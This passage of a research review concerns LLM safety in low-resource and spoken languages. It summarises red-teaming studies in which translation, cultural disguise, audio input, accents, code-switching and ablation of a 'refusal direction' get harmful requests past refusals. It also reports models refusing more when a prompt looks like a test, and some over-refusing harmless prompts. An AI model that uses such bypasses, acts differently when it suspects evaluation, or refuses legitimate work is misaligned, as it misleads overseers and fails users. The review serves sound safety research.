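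The wording of the requests probably matters more. The English requests in *LSR* are blunt questions about killing or poisoning someone. Faruna wrote the West African ones separately in each language and set them in familiar contexts, such as a royal court, a historical tale or traditional medicine, so the comparison changes both the language and the disguise. Faruna reports that disguising English requests also raised compliance, though less than changing the language did, but gives no refusal rates for them. The disguised requests in *LSR* resemble the conversations that Marx and Dunaiski replayed, where requests with hidden intentions often avoided refusal in every language.

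The scoring differs too. *LSR* looks for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it can count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. It also counts any reply shorter than 20 words as a refusal, which can cause the opposite error. With 14 requests per language, each request changes the refusal rate by about seven percentage points. The fall from about 13 refusals in English to five in Igala is unlikely to be due to chance, but Igala and Yoruba differ by only about three refusals. *LSR* measures lost refusals as 1 minus the ratio of a language's refusal rate to the English rate, which should give 0.61 for Igala. The published figure of 0.55 is the difference between the two rates, 90 and 35 per cent.

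Refusal rates may also depend on whether a prompt looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gave models harmful prompts in English and several Indian languages, with cues suggesting either ordinary use or an evaluation. With the ordinary-use cue, Qwen3-32B refused 80.9 per cent of prompts in English and 63.8 per cent in Kannada. When the prompt explicitly mentioned an evaluation, the rates rose to 91.5 and 88.9 per cent, narrowing the gap from 17 percentage points to less than three. Stock phrases from a well-known test set might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this.

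In the same study, Gemma-3-27B refused more often in Kannada (93.0 per cent) and Telugu (91.5) than in English (71.9), so refusal rates do not always fall outside English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a set of human-checked tests from 2026, two models' results in Kiswahili differed by as much as 31 points. One model's result in a language is therefore weak evidence of how another model will perform.

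### Understanding a request and complying with it

A model can give a harmful answer on purpose, so to speak, only if it has understood the question. As a first approximation:

P(harmful answer) = P(understood) × P(complies once it has understood)

Suppose a model understands 30 per cent of harmful requests in some language and complies with 40 per cent of those it understands. It then gives harmful answers to 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 per cent of all harmful requests. If a new version with the same safety training understands 90 per cent and still complies with 40 per cent of those, the rate triples to 0.90 × 0.40 = 36 per cent.

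The 12 per cent figure is also ambiguous. A model that understands 90 per cent of requests and complies with about 13 per cent of those would produce the same figure. It would be much safer than a model with accidental safety, whose figure is low because it often fails to understand requests.

In the results of Yong and colleagues, Guarani appears far safer than Zulu, with harmful answers to 16 per cent of requests against 53. But GPT-4's replies to two-thirds of the Guarani requests were unclear, because it wrote nonsense, merely translated the request, or mistook the "script" in a request about hacking for the script of a play. When the unclear replies are excluded, the share of harmful answers is 47 per cent in Guarani, 49 in Scots Gaelic, 76 in Zulu and 86 in Hmong, against 1 per cent in English, and Hmong moves from third place to first. This correction is rough, because it also excludes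 replies that translated the request, which presumably requires understanding it.

Deng and colleagues observed something similar when they translated the English jailbreak text into the language of each prompt. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.9 to 58.7 per cent, and it fell most in the low-resource languages. They suggest that the model no longer fully understood the jailbreak.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested this more directly by asking models to summarise, in English, the aim of harmful requests. Four small models identified 99.2 per cent of the aims when the request was in English, but only 10.0 to 48.4 per cent in four lower-resource languages. The share of their answers that were harmful fell from 64.3 per cent in English to 52.7 per cent in the lower-resource languages, but they did not refuse more often. Of the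 harmless answers these models gave in English, 70.1 per cent were real refusals. In the six other languages tested, the share was between 23.3 and 60.8 per cent, and many of the other harmless answers were unusable or missed the point. Larger and commercial models mostly did refuse.

Harmful answers fell much less in that study than understanding did, so the simple formula leaves something out. A model may catch one dangerous word, miss the rest of the question and still write something harmful. The complete version adds a second term:

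P(harmful answer) = P(understood) × P(harmful if understood) + P(not understood) × P(harmful if not understood)

The second term can be large when the task needs little understanding, such as repeating a slur. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory speech, models understood 97.0 per cent of the English material and 89.1 per cent of the Bangla, but they reproduced the offensive words at the same rate, 92.8 per cent, in both languages.

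For an unwritten language, the formula predicts few deliberate harmful answers at first, because models have learned so little of it. The risk would then grow as developers add recordings and transcripts to make their services more useful, unless safety improves at the same pace.

### The Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin study

Most of the tests so far measured harm or refusal but not whether the model understood the request. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) had native speakers judge both. They assembled 400 harmful requests in English, 100 each on hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. They adapted 172 from existing test sets and wrote the other 228 about Nigerian situations, such as election rumours on WhatsApp. A linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba,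 and a native speaker translated the requests into Nigerian Pidgin by hand. Each request stated its harmful purpose openly, in a single message.

Six models responded to all 1,200 prompts. Two native speakers per language scored a 30 per cent sample of the answers (120 per model in each language), and a third person settled disagreements. A request counted as understood if the answer showed a grasp of it, whether or not the answer was harmful. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of requests refused, answered harmfully and understood, in that order. The categories overlap, so the three percentages do not add up to 100.

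| Model | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 13 / 98 | 55 / 6 / 92 | 67 / 12 / 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 18 / 50 | 1 / 41 / 72 | 37 / 23 / 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 16 / 74 | 0 / 31 / 31 | 36 / 31 / 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 34 / 82 | 0 / 11 / 8 | 8 / 46 / 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 13 / 99 | 1 / 1 / 8 | 27 / 28 / 87 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 60 / 68 | 0 / 25 / 28 | 4 / 48 / 52 |

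Refusals nearly disappeared in Yoruba for every model except Gemini, but harmful answers also fell in four of the six models. Three of those four plainly did so because they didn't understand the requests. Qwen3 gave harmful answers to only 1 per cent of the Yoruba requests, but it understood only 8 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes just repeated the prompt, and Aya 101 produced stock phrases unrelated to it.

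Aya 101 fits the simple formula closely. Its harmful answers amounted to 88 per cent of the requests it understood in English, 89 per cent in Yoruba and 92 per cent in Pidgin. These rates are about equal, so the model appeared safer in Yoruba only because it understood fewer requests. Its developer, Cohere, had trained it on 101 languages including Yoruba, but this evidently gave it neither a good command of the language nor safe answers.

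GPT-4o mini's safety training failed to transfer to Yoruba. The model refused 47 per cent of requests in English and 1 per cent in Yoruba, while its harmful answers rose from 18 to 41 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B refused no requests in Yoruba, and its harmful answers nearly doubled although it understood less than half as many requests as in English. But a model does not have to be less safe in a low-resource language. Gemini understood 92 per cent of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful answers to 6 per cent.

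Nigerian Pidgin is a cleaner comparison because the models understood much more of it. Qwen3's understanding dropped only from 99 to 87 per cent, yet its harmful answers rose from 13 to 28 per cent, an increase that ignorance of the language cannot explain. People use Pidgin mainly for everyday conversation, so it is perhaps the closest to a primarily oral language in any of these tests. But it shares much of its vocabulary with English, which helps models in a way that Hadza would not.

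Results also varied by type of request. The six models gave harmful answers to an average of 44 per cent of Pidgin requests involving cultural stereotypes. They refused about half of the requests for harmful instructions in both English and Pidgin, and gave harmful answers to 27 per cent in each language. They refused 40 per cent of requests involving political manipulation in English, but 12 per cent in Yoruba.

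The comprehension scores need some caution. GPT-4o mini certainly understands more than 50 per cent of plain English requests. Its low score probably reflects short refusals, which do not show a judge whether the model understood the request, and the same problem may affect its score in Pidgin. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B produced more harmful answers (11 per cent, or about 13 answers) than answers that showed understanding (8 per cent, or about 10), so some of the harmful answers must have shown no understanding. Because these counts are so low, small differences in the table mean little.

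### When refusal rates mislead

Automated scoring can count a model's confused replies as compliance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested 572 harmful prompts in 14 languages and used a classifier called WildGuard to decide whether each reply was a refusal. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9 per cent of the prompts in Yoruba. The Nigerian judges found that the same model understood 8 per cent of Yoruba requests and answered 11 per cent harmfully. The prompts differed, but replies that neither refused nor helped probably account for most of the gap between 83 and 11 per cent.

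The problem affects *LSR* too, which reports a refusal rate of 55 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash in Yoruba. Anyanwu and colleagues recorded the same refusal rate for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, but found harmful answers in only 6 per cent of cases. A refusal rate this low therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model often gives harmful answers.

A model can also appear to refuse harmful requests because it handles the language poorly. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa and found that its refusal rate made it look very safe before any extra training. The paper attributes this to the model's limited ability to write Hausa, as almost all the refusals were of poor quality. Tests with harmless prompts can expose the problem, because a model that refuses most of those has not learned to recognise harmful ones.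 In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, one small Mistral model refused 61.6 per cent of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

Other answers fall between refusal and compliance. In the human-checked tests described above, models replying in Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. A keyword search would probably count the warning as a refusal.

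### Why safety training transfers poorly

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns languages from an enormous body of text. Later training teaches it, among other things, what to refuse. Deng and colleagues point out that pre-training covers many languages, while the later training concentrates on English. A model can therefore learn enough Bengali to answer a dangerous question without learning to refuse it in Bengali.

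Adding safety examples helps less in languages that models saw little of during pre-training. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and found that most attribute weaker safety to uneven coverage in pre-training. They cite 2024 work by Shen and colleagues, in which safety training mainly helped the languages that models had already seen often. Models also tend to split words in under-represented scripts and in languages with complex word forms into many small fragments, which makes the meaning harder to recover.

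The amount of text in a language only partly explains how often models refuse harmful requests. Japanese and Korean both have a great deal of text online, yet in tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 25 per cent of harmful prompts in Japanese and 29 per cent in Korean, compared with 10 per cent in Thai and 9 per cent in Polish.

Wang and colleagues looked inside the models for the cause. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Averaging these over many harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones gives a "refusal direction":

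refusal direction = average activations (harmful) − average activations (harmless)

A model stopped refusing when the researchers removed this component from its activations, and refused more often when they added more of it. The direction they calculated from English prompts also worked in the other languages, as did directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai. Removing the English direction from Gemma 2 9B raised its compliance in Yoruba from 57 to 87 per cent. These models seem to have one refusal mechanism that many languages share, so the failures must have another source.

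The paper's explanation is that the mechanism often fails to switch on. In English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form two separate clusters. In other languages the clusters overlap, and the prompts that got past the model's defences lay between them. The evidence is mixed. On a standard measure of separation, Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet the model refused nearly everything in German and very little in Yoruba, so poor separation on this measure does not by itself predict failure.

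Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore repeated the work with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 5 per cent of harmful prompts in English, 25 per cent in Belarusian, 88 per cent in Bashkir and 92 per cent in Tajik. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts weakened in roughly the same order. Adding the English refusal direction cut the failure rate to 1 per cent in Belarusian, but only to 41 per cent in Bashkir and 43 per cent in Tajik. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik prompts did not reliably control refusal in any language, including their own.

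This suggests that the shared mechanism is weaker in languages the model knows less well. But Ivanova counts every reply that is not a refusal as compliance, so the 88 and 92 per cent may include confused replies. The prompts were translated with Google's software, and no native speakers of the three languages checked them. Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

Researchers disagree about whether models recognise harm in such languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compared activations in 23 languages and argues that models recognise harmful requests but fail to refuse them. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) replies that such tests are too easy. If the harmless prompts are about cooking and the harmful ones about weapons, a detector can tell them apart by topic alone. On easy examples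 like these, a detector trained in one language ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 98 per cent of the time in Amharic and Swahili. Its performance collapsed when the harmless prompts closely resembled harmful ones, as "how do I kill weeds?" resembles a question about killing a person, and the collapse was worse in languages with fewer resources.

The second paper covers only nine languages, but its test is closer to what a safe model must do, since real questions about pesticides and medicines are close to the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers some support, though its evidence is correlational. Its low-resource prompts were only weakly connected to the patterns that models use for safety in English, whether the prompts were literal translations or used local expressions.

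None of this work includes an unwritten language, and Wang and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data. If the trend from Belarusian to Bashkir continues, a model that had just begun to learn an unwritten language would barely be able to tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one.

### Dangerous advice without an attacker

People can also receive harmful answers without trying to defeat a safeguard. Deng and colleagues call this the unintentional scenario and give the example of a person in need of help who asks how to hide self-harm. ChatGPT responded safely in English and Chinese but not in Thai or Swahili.

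In other cases the question itself is innocent. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) asked the open model in Hausa about the health benefits of two products common in northern Nigeria. *Fiya-fiya* is an insecticide, and *shinkafar bera* is a rat poison containing highly toxic aluminium phosphide. The model identified the insecticide as moringa leaves and praised their nutritional value. It described the rat poison as an edible locust. In a quick survey of 61 people, 98 per cent knew that the products were poisonous, and the rest had not heard of them.

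Inuwa-Dutse calls the behaviour "linguistic reward hacking", meaning that the model prioritises fluent Hausa over truth and safety, and reports that thanking or praising the model made the behaviour worse. The published examples fit a simpler explanation, that the model had not learned the words and guessed their meaning. It made the same kind of mistake when asked how farmers grow *taliya* (spaghetti), and gave planting dates.

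The study shows that such errors happen, but it gives no failure rate and no comparison with English. Some of the questions were also deliberately misleading. Asking about the health benefits of a product invites the model to assume that it has some. A farmer would more likely ask how to use the insecticide, or what to do after a child has swallowed it.

Misunderstanding kept harmful answers down in the Yoruba tests, but here it led to a dangerous answer to an innocent question. A refusal rate would not record this failure, because there was nothing to refuse. A guard model that does not recognize the word *fiya-fiya* might also miss it, since a paragraph about nutritious leaves looks like sound advice. Models probably fail to recognize many more local names for pesticides, medicines and plants in languages with less text than Hausa, which has more than 100 million speakers. Farm and health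 lines attract questions about these things, and a caller who cannot read the label on the packet is less likely to notice the mistake.

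## Are models less safe when a request is spoken?

The tests in Yoruba, Igala and isiZulu used typed requests, but many speakers of primarily oral languages would reach a model by voice. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested speech models with harmful spoken requests. Three also compared speech with writing. Two of those found more harmful answers to speech, although the choice of model mattered more, and the third found that speech was sometimes safer. All four used major languages, mostly European ones.

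### Real voices in five languages

*Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the RedVox benchmark, surveyed 38 speech models and found only 11 with a documented safety evaluation in named languages. Eight of those 11 evaluations were in English alone. The other three added Korean, a group of three Southeast Asian languages, and a group of seven European and East Asian languages. None included an African, South Asian or Indigenous language.

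To build the benchmark, 52 researchers adapted harmful requests and social stereotypes from two written test sets in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In the spoken version, a volunteer reads the harmful part aloud and types a short follow-up. In one recording, the volunteer announces a plan to open an illegal gambling parlour, then asks for advice in the typed text. In the comparison version, the volunteer types the whole request, and the model also receives six seconds of silence or background noise. Only half of the volunteers agreed to release their recordings, so the main results come from 26 voices.

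GPT-5.5 sorted the answers into four levels: safe, accidentally safe, controversial and unsafe. A safe answer shows that the model understood the request and discouraged it. A controversial answer is neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, and an unsafe answer helps with the request or endorses it.

Across eight models, 5.1 per cent of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0 per cent in the other four languages. The share of controversial answers rose less, from 10.3 to 13.0 per cent. The harmful part was typed in about three-quarters of the entries, so these rates do not measure spoken requests alone. The table gives each model's results over all five languages.

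| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 5.4% | 12.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16.1% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| Voxtral | 21.9% | 18.4% | 0.8% |

Most of the gap between languages came from the open models. Voxtral's unsafe rate was about 14 per cent in English and 28 per cent in Spanish and French. Phi-4-Multimodal ranked second to last, even though its documented safety testing was the broadest of any model in the survey and covered all five of these languages.

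The true unsafe rates are probably higher than the published ones. When native speakers labelled 250 of the answers by hand, GPT-5.5 had recognised only 57 per cent of those they considered unsafe, and had labelled most of the rest of these unsafe answers controversial. It recognised 67 per cent in English and 50 to 62 per cent in the other languages, so the real gap between English and the other languages may be wider than the published one, although the samples for each language were small.

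GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate, but 9.9 per cent of its answers (16 per cent in German) were safe only because it misunderstood the request. Its result would still have been good without these misunderstandings, because if it had treated those requests as it treated the rest, its unsafe and controversial answers would have risen only from 4.3 to about 4.8 per cent. However, a leading voice model misunderstood about one request in ten in languages with plentiful speech data.

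### Typed, silent and spoken versions

Models gave harmful answers most often when the harmful part of the request was spoken. In that case, about 10 to 44 per cent of answers were unsafe or controversial, depending on the model. In most of the open models, even adding a silent recording to the same typed request raised this share, by up to 20 percentage points for Voxtral.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the effect of each version while holding the model and language constant. They used odds, meaning the chance of an unsafe or controversial answer divided by the chance of a harmless one. Taking the odds for speech as 1, the odds were 0.66 for typed text with silence and 0.38 for typed text alone. Adding silence therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.7, and speaking the harmful part multiplied them by about another 1.5:

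0.38 × 1.7 × 1.5 ≈ 1

Attaching any audio thus accounted for nearly half of the rise in the odds (0.28 of 0.62). Silence contains no words to mishear, so transcription errors cannot explain that part. A more likely cause is that developers did most safety training on text, and its effect weakens when the input has a different form. The choice of model mattered far more than either step. Replacing GPT-realtime-2 with Voxtral multiplied the odds by about 30, and replacing English with Spanish roughly doubled them.

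The spoken version also split each request between a recording and a typed question, and the split itself may have had an effect. RedVox has no version in which the whole request is spoken, as it would be in a call to a phone service. Savoldi and colleagues left it out because models understand fully spoken instructions less well, and irrelevant answers would have complicated the comparison.

### Requests made entirely in speech

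Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, tested fully spoken requests, in a collection called Multi-AudioJail. They translated the 520 AdvBench instructions into German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and used synthetic voices to read the translations and the English originals aloud. They chose five open models that had refused nearly all harmful requests in an earlier English voice test.

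On average, the models gave harmful answers to 3.86 per cent of written requests and 6.23 per cent of spoken ones. The difference was largest in German, at 3.92 per cent for written requests and 12.31 per cent for spoken ones. There was almost no difference in Portuguese, and in English the rate was slightly lower for spoken requests (2.02 per cent) than for written ones (2.38 per cent). The paper's abstract reports that speech was 3.1 times as successful as text at eliciting harmful answers, but that ratio is for German alone. Across all six languages, it is 1.6.

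The English figures are too low to mean much. A manual check found that Llama Guard 3, the guard model that judged the answers, wrongly flagged about 1.6 per cent of them. The German increase is well above that error rate.

These models understood the other languages less well than English, answering 58 to 66 per cent of simple spoken questions correctly, compared with 90 per cent in English. They still gave more harmful answers in those languages, so they evidently understood enough to comply with harmful requests.

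*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in wearable devices, also found that models understood safety risks better when questions arrived as text than as synthetic speech. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was the only exception. The drop with speech was smaller for closed models than for open ones.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent pattern in English and Chinese. It tested open models and models from Google and OpenAI on 22 kinds of task, using mostly synthetic voices. The models stayed fairly safe in both text and speech without a jailbreak, but with one they were less safe when the request was written, because they tended to give long, detailed answers to text and short refusals to audio. Jailbreaks are often elaborate, and some of that detail may be lost in speech. The requests in RedVox and in Multi-AudioJail's undistorted recordings were plain, which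 may be why the results differ.

Some models disclosed private information more often when the request was spoken. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed details such as identity numbers and passwords in response to 23.9 per cent of written requests and 77.7 per cent of clear spoken ones. The open models disclosed slightly less in speech than in writing, although their rates were above 60 per cent in both. A developer therefore cannot assume that a result for typed requests will hold for speech, or predict whether the rate will rise or fall.

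### Does an accent make a difference?

Roh and colleagues report a case in which a model gave harmful answers to 61 per cent of English requests spoken in a Kenyan accent. In RedVox, five native and 13 non-native speakers of English recorded requests. Being non-native made little or no difference in five of the eight models, a small difference in Gemma 4 and Voxtral, and a moderate difference in GPT-realtime-2.

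Much of this conflict comes from combining different kinds of recording. For one set, Roh and colleagues used synthetic voices trained on English from Australia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Singapore and South Africa. In clear audio, the rate of harmful answers averaged between 2.1 and 3.2 per cent for these accents, slightly above the 2.0 per cent for American English. The Kenyan figure of 61 per cent comes from recordings that the researchers deliberately distorted, and the distortion explains nearly all of the increase. The same distortion raised the same model's rate to 52 per cent for the Australian accent. Averaged over the five models, the rates for distorted audio were between 30 and 33 per cent for all six accents.

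Even the effect of distortion is uncertain. When Whisper transcribed the distorted Kenyan recordings, it made about as many errors as there were words, so it is unclear how a model could have understood most of the requests. The models may have understood the recordings better than Whisper did, or Llama Guard may have flagged responses that did not answer the request. Roh and colleagues checked Llama Guard's labels by hand only for a milder form of distortion.

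Synthesisers built for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, did produce a large effect in clear audio when they read English text. The rate of harmful answers averaged 11.4 per cent, ranging from 2.8 per cent for the Chinese voices to 19.3 per cent for the Japanese ones. A synthesiser that pronounces English words with Japanese sounds may not resemble any Japanese person speaking English.

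The choice of models does not explain the disagreement well, because both studies tested Qwen2-Audio. It gave harmful answers to 2.9 per cent of requests in the voices trained on accented English and to 33.2 per cent in the Japanese synthetic voices. In RedVox, which used real people, being a non-native speaker had at most a negligible effect on this model. The prompts may have contributed, since RedVox's typed follow-up could help a model that had misheard the recording. But Roh and colleagues used the same number of English prompts for both sets of voices and still found a fourfold difference, so voice type is the best explanation. The accent differences that Aloufi and colleagues observed also came from synthetic voices.

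GPT-realtime-2 mainly gave non-native speakers more irrelevant answers, not more harmful ones. It would presumably misunderstand their innocent questions too. But all the volunteers were researchers, so their recordings are weak evidence of how models would respond to an elderly farmer on a bad phone line.

### Mixing languages in speech

*SpeechJBB* tests code-switching with 100 harmful requests and 100 similar but harmless ones. The requests were translated from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and the languages were combined in ten pairs. Native speakers checked the wording and the synthetic recordings. Nine models responded to requests made entirely in speech, and GPT-4.1 classified each response as a refusal, a deflection (missing the point) or a harmful answer.

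| Harmful requests | Refused | Deflected | Answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English mixed with another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Models helped with 70.9 per cent of harmless requests in one language but only 55.7 per cent in mixtures without English, and deflections rose from 4.6 to 16.7 per cent. Models therefore understood mixed speech less well, yet they gave more harmful answers. If deflections are left out, the share of harmful answers rises from 16.7 to 23.1 per cent.

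Mixing may not be responsible for all of the increase. The average for single languages includes English, generally the safest of the five, while the last row of the table excludes it. If the models had given no harmful answers at all in English, the average for the other four languages would have been:

16.4 × 5 / 4 = 20.5 per cent

That is almost the same as the 20.9 per cent for mixtures without English. The English rate was presumably above zero, so mixing probably has some effect of its own, but less than the table suggests. The lack of English matters in places such as Senegal, where many people mix Wolof with French.

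Voxtral was again the least safe model. In mixtures without English, it responded properly to 68.5 per cent of the harmless requests but gave harmful answers to 49.8 per cent of the harmful ones, so poor comprehension was not its main problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the safest, with harmful answers to 4.8 per cent of all requests. Newer Gemini models also did well in RedVox, which suggests that tests with synthetic voices can show which models are weakest and strongest, even if they are a poor guide to accents.

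The researchers had only one model, Audio Flamingo 3, transcribe each request before answering, somewhat like a cascade. Its deflections rose from 9.6 per cent for requests in a single language to 27.3 per cent for requests that mixed languages other than English, the largest increase of any model. Its harmful answers also rose, from 23.6 to 27.8 per cent. Transcribing requests first did not make the model safe, although this is only one model.

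### Danger in the voice or the setting

Some requests are dangerous only because of who is asking or who else is listening. Half of *VoxSafeBench* tests such cases, where the transcript is harmless. For example, a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb, or someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away. The model should include a warning or refuse to answer.

GPT-4o-Audio directly answered every request spoken in a child's voice, while Gemini 3 Pro warned or refused in 39.5 per cent of cases. When a written note stated that the speaker was a child, the most cautious text model warned or refused in 92.5 per cent of cases. With slurred speech, Gemini 3 Pro responded cautiously in 76.1 per cent of cases and GPT-4o-Audio in 2.7 per cent. Further tests on the same recordings showed that models could often identify a child's voice when asked about it, but failed to take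 it into account when answering requests.

The models differed even more on privacy. When a caller asked about pregnancy or losing a job while other people could be heard in the background, Gemini 3 Pro warned the caller or postponed its answer in 94.3 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for GPT-4o-Audio. This difference could matter on a shared phone or in a crowded house.

Such cues may carry over to an unwritten language more easily than words. A child's voice and a room full of people sound broadly similar in any language. Slurring and agitation could be harder to recognise, because languages differ in rhythm and tone. The recordings used deliberately obvious cues, so models would probably do worse on real calls.

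### The missing languages

No published test from 2026 appears to measure how often models refuse spoken requests in an African, South Asian or Indigenous language. The closest work either omits speech or measures something else.

The broadest spoken collection accompanies *AudioGuard* and contains more than 10,000 clips in 17 languages. The translated clips were made with Google Translate and synthetic voices. *AudioGuard* uses the collection to test whether guard models flag dangerous audio, which does not show whether an assistant would refuse to answer it. *IndicFDB* (2026) has 12,350 samples in ten languages spoken in India, including Telugu, Punjabi and Malayalam. It tests how well voice agents handle pauses and interruptions, not whether they are safe. But its scale suggests that a shortage of recordings is not the only reason there is no similar safety test.

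Researchers have tested typed prompts much more than spoken ones. *IndicJR* (2026) tested jailbreaks in 12 South Asian languages and found that they worked more often in a language's own script than in Latin letters. *TukaBench* includes written, code-switched requests in six African languages.

*Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) addresses voice assistants because companies are building language models into them, but its prompts are written too. Open models gave more biased answers in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, than in English. The results for Hinglish were not statistically different from those for the other Indian languages. In *SpeechJBB*, by contrast, adding English kept harmful answers close to the level for a single language. English words may therefore offer less protection when the other language has less training data, although the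 two studies measured different kinds of harm.

### What to expect in an unwritten language

There are two reasons to expect more harmful answers in these languages. First, models have very little speech to learn from, and probably no spoken examples of requests they should refuse. The rate of unsafe answers was nearly twice as high in four of Europe's best-resourced languages as in English, and *SpeechJBB* predicts larger failures in languages with less safety training data. Second, audio itself seems to weaken refusals, as the silent recordings showed, and speakers of an unwritten language cannot type their requests in that language instead.

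Accidental safety could nevertheless keep measured harm low. SALMONN, the weakest of the nine models in *SpeechJBB* at transcription, may be an example. It appeared to become safer as the speech became harder. Its harmful answers fell from 24.8 per cent for requests in a single language to 10.7 per cent for mixtures of languages that excluded English, while its refusals rose from 72 to 84 per cent. But it also refused 61.8 per cent of harmless requests in a single language, so its refusals were poor evidence that it had recognised danger.

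A typed test in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. On 75 other requests, which the model could attempt in every language tested, it gave no unsafe answers in English and five to eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

The spoken tests in European languages mostly involve models that understand a request but have learned to refuse mainly in English text. Models probably understand too little Hadza for those results to apply. But they could come to understand requests in a language closely related to ones they already handle before they learn to refuse reliably in it, even if no developer planned to support it.

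## How can safety be tested in a language that is rarely written?

Even the spoken tests in European languages started from written requests. That would not work in Hadza, so a Hadza test has to start from speech. Researchers have tried many of the steps such a test would need, but apparently never all of them together.

### What existing tests cover

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 sets of tests, of which 27 measure safety and 10 measure general ability in a language. All but three use only text. Of those three, one pairs text with images, one tests general ability in Indian languages, partly through speech, and one, MuTox, tests whether software can detect toxic speech. None of the 37 measures how an assistant responds to a harmful spoken request. The review covers the field as of late 2025, so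 it leaves out RedVox and SpeechJBB.

Only seven of the 27 safety datasets focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability datasets. Researchers can evidently collect material in these languages, but they have mostly used it to test models' abilities rather than safety. Eighteen of the safety datasets do not account for dialects or code-switching, which are hard to avoid in recorded speech.

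Native speakers wrote all the material in eight of the 37 sets. Two sets consist entirely of translations from English, two are synthetic, and 25 combine several methods. The number of fully translated sets probably understates how common translation is. Mustafa and Wu give MultiJail partial credit for native material, although its prompts are translations from English. When the second author rescored 12 of the sets, the two scorers agreed only slightly better than chance on how native the material was, with a kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Machine translations make up 77 per cent of the 1.91 million samples in the training data for the guard model PolyGuard.

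For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts from the main computational-linguistics conferences and workshops. They discarded 28 per cent as irrelevant and sorted the rest by language.

| Year | English only | Another language, or several | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
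| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

The survey describes a growing gap between English and other languages. The difference in the number of papers rose from 5 to 83, but the English-only share has stayed at roughly three-quarters or more throughout. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as many papers as English. Afrikaans appeared in a single paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers did not state that they studied English.

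Few safety datasets cover the languages with the least digital data. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers whose datasets cover 111 languages. It found that 89.7 per cent of the datasets include at least one of the world's best-resourced languages, while 7.7 per cent include a language with virtually no digital data. Most unwritten languages would belong to that last group.

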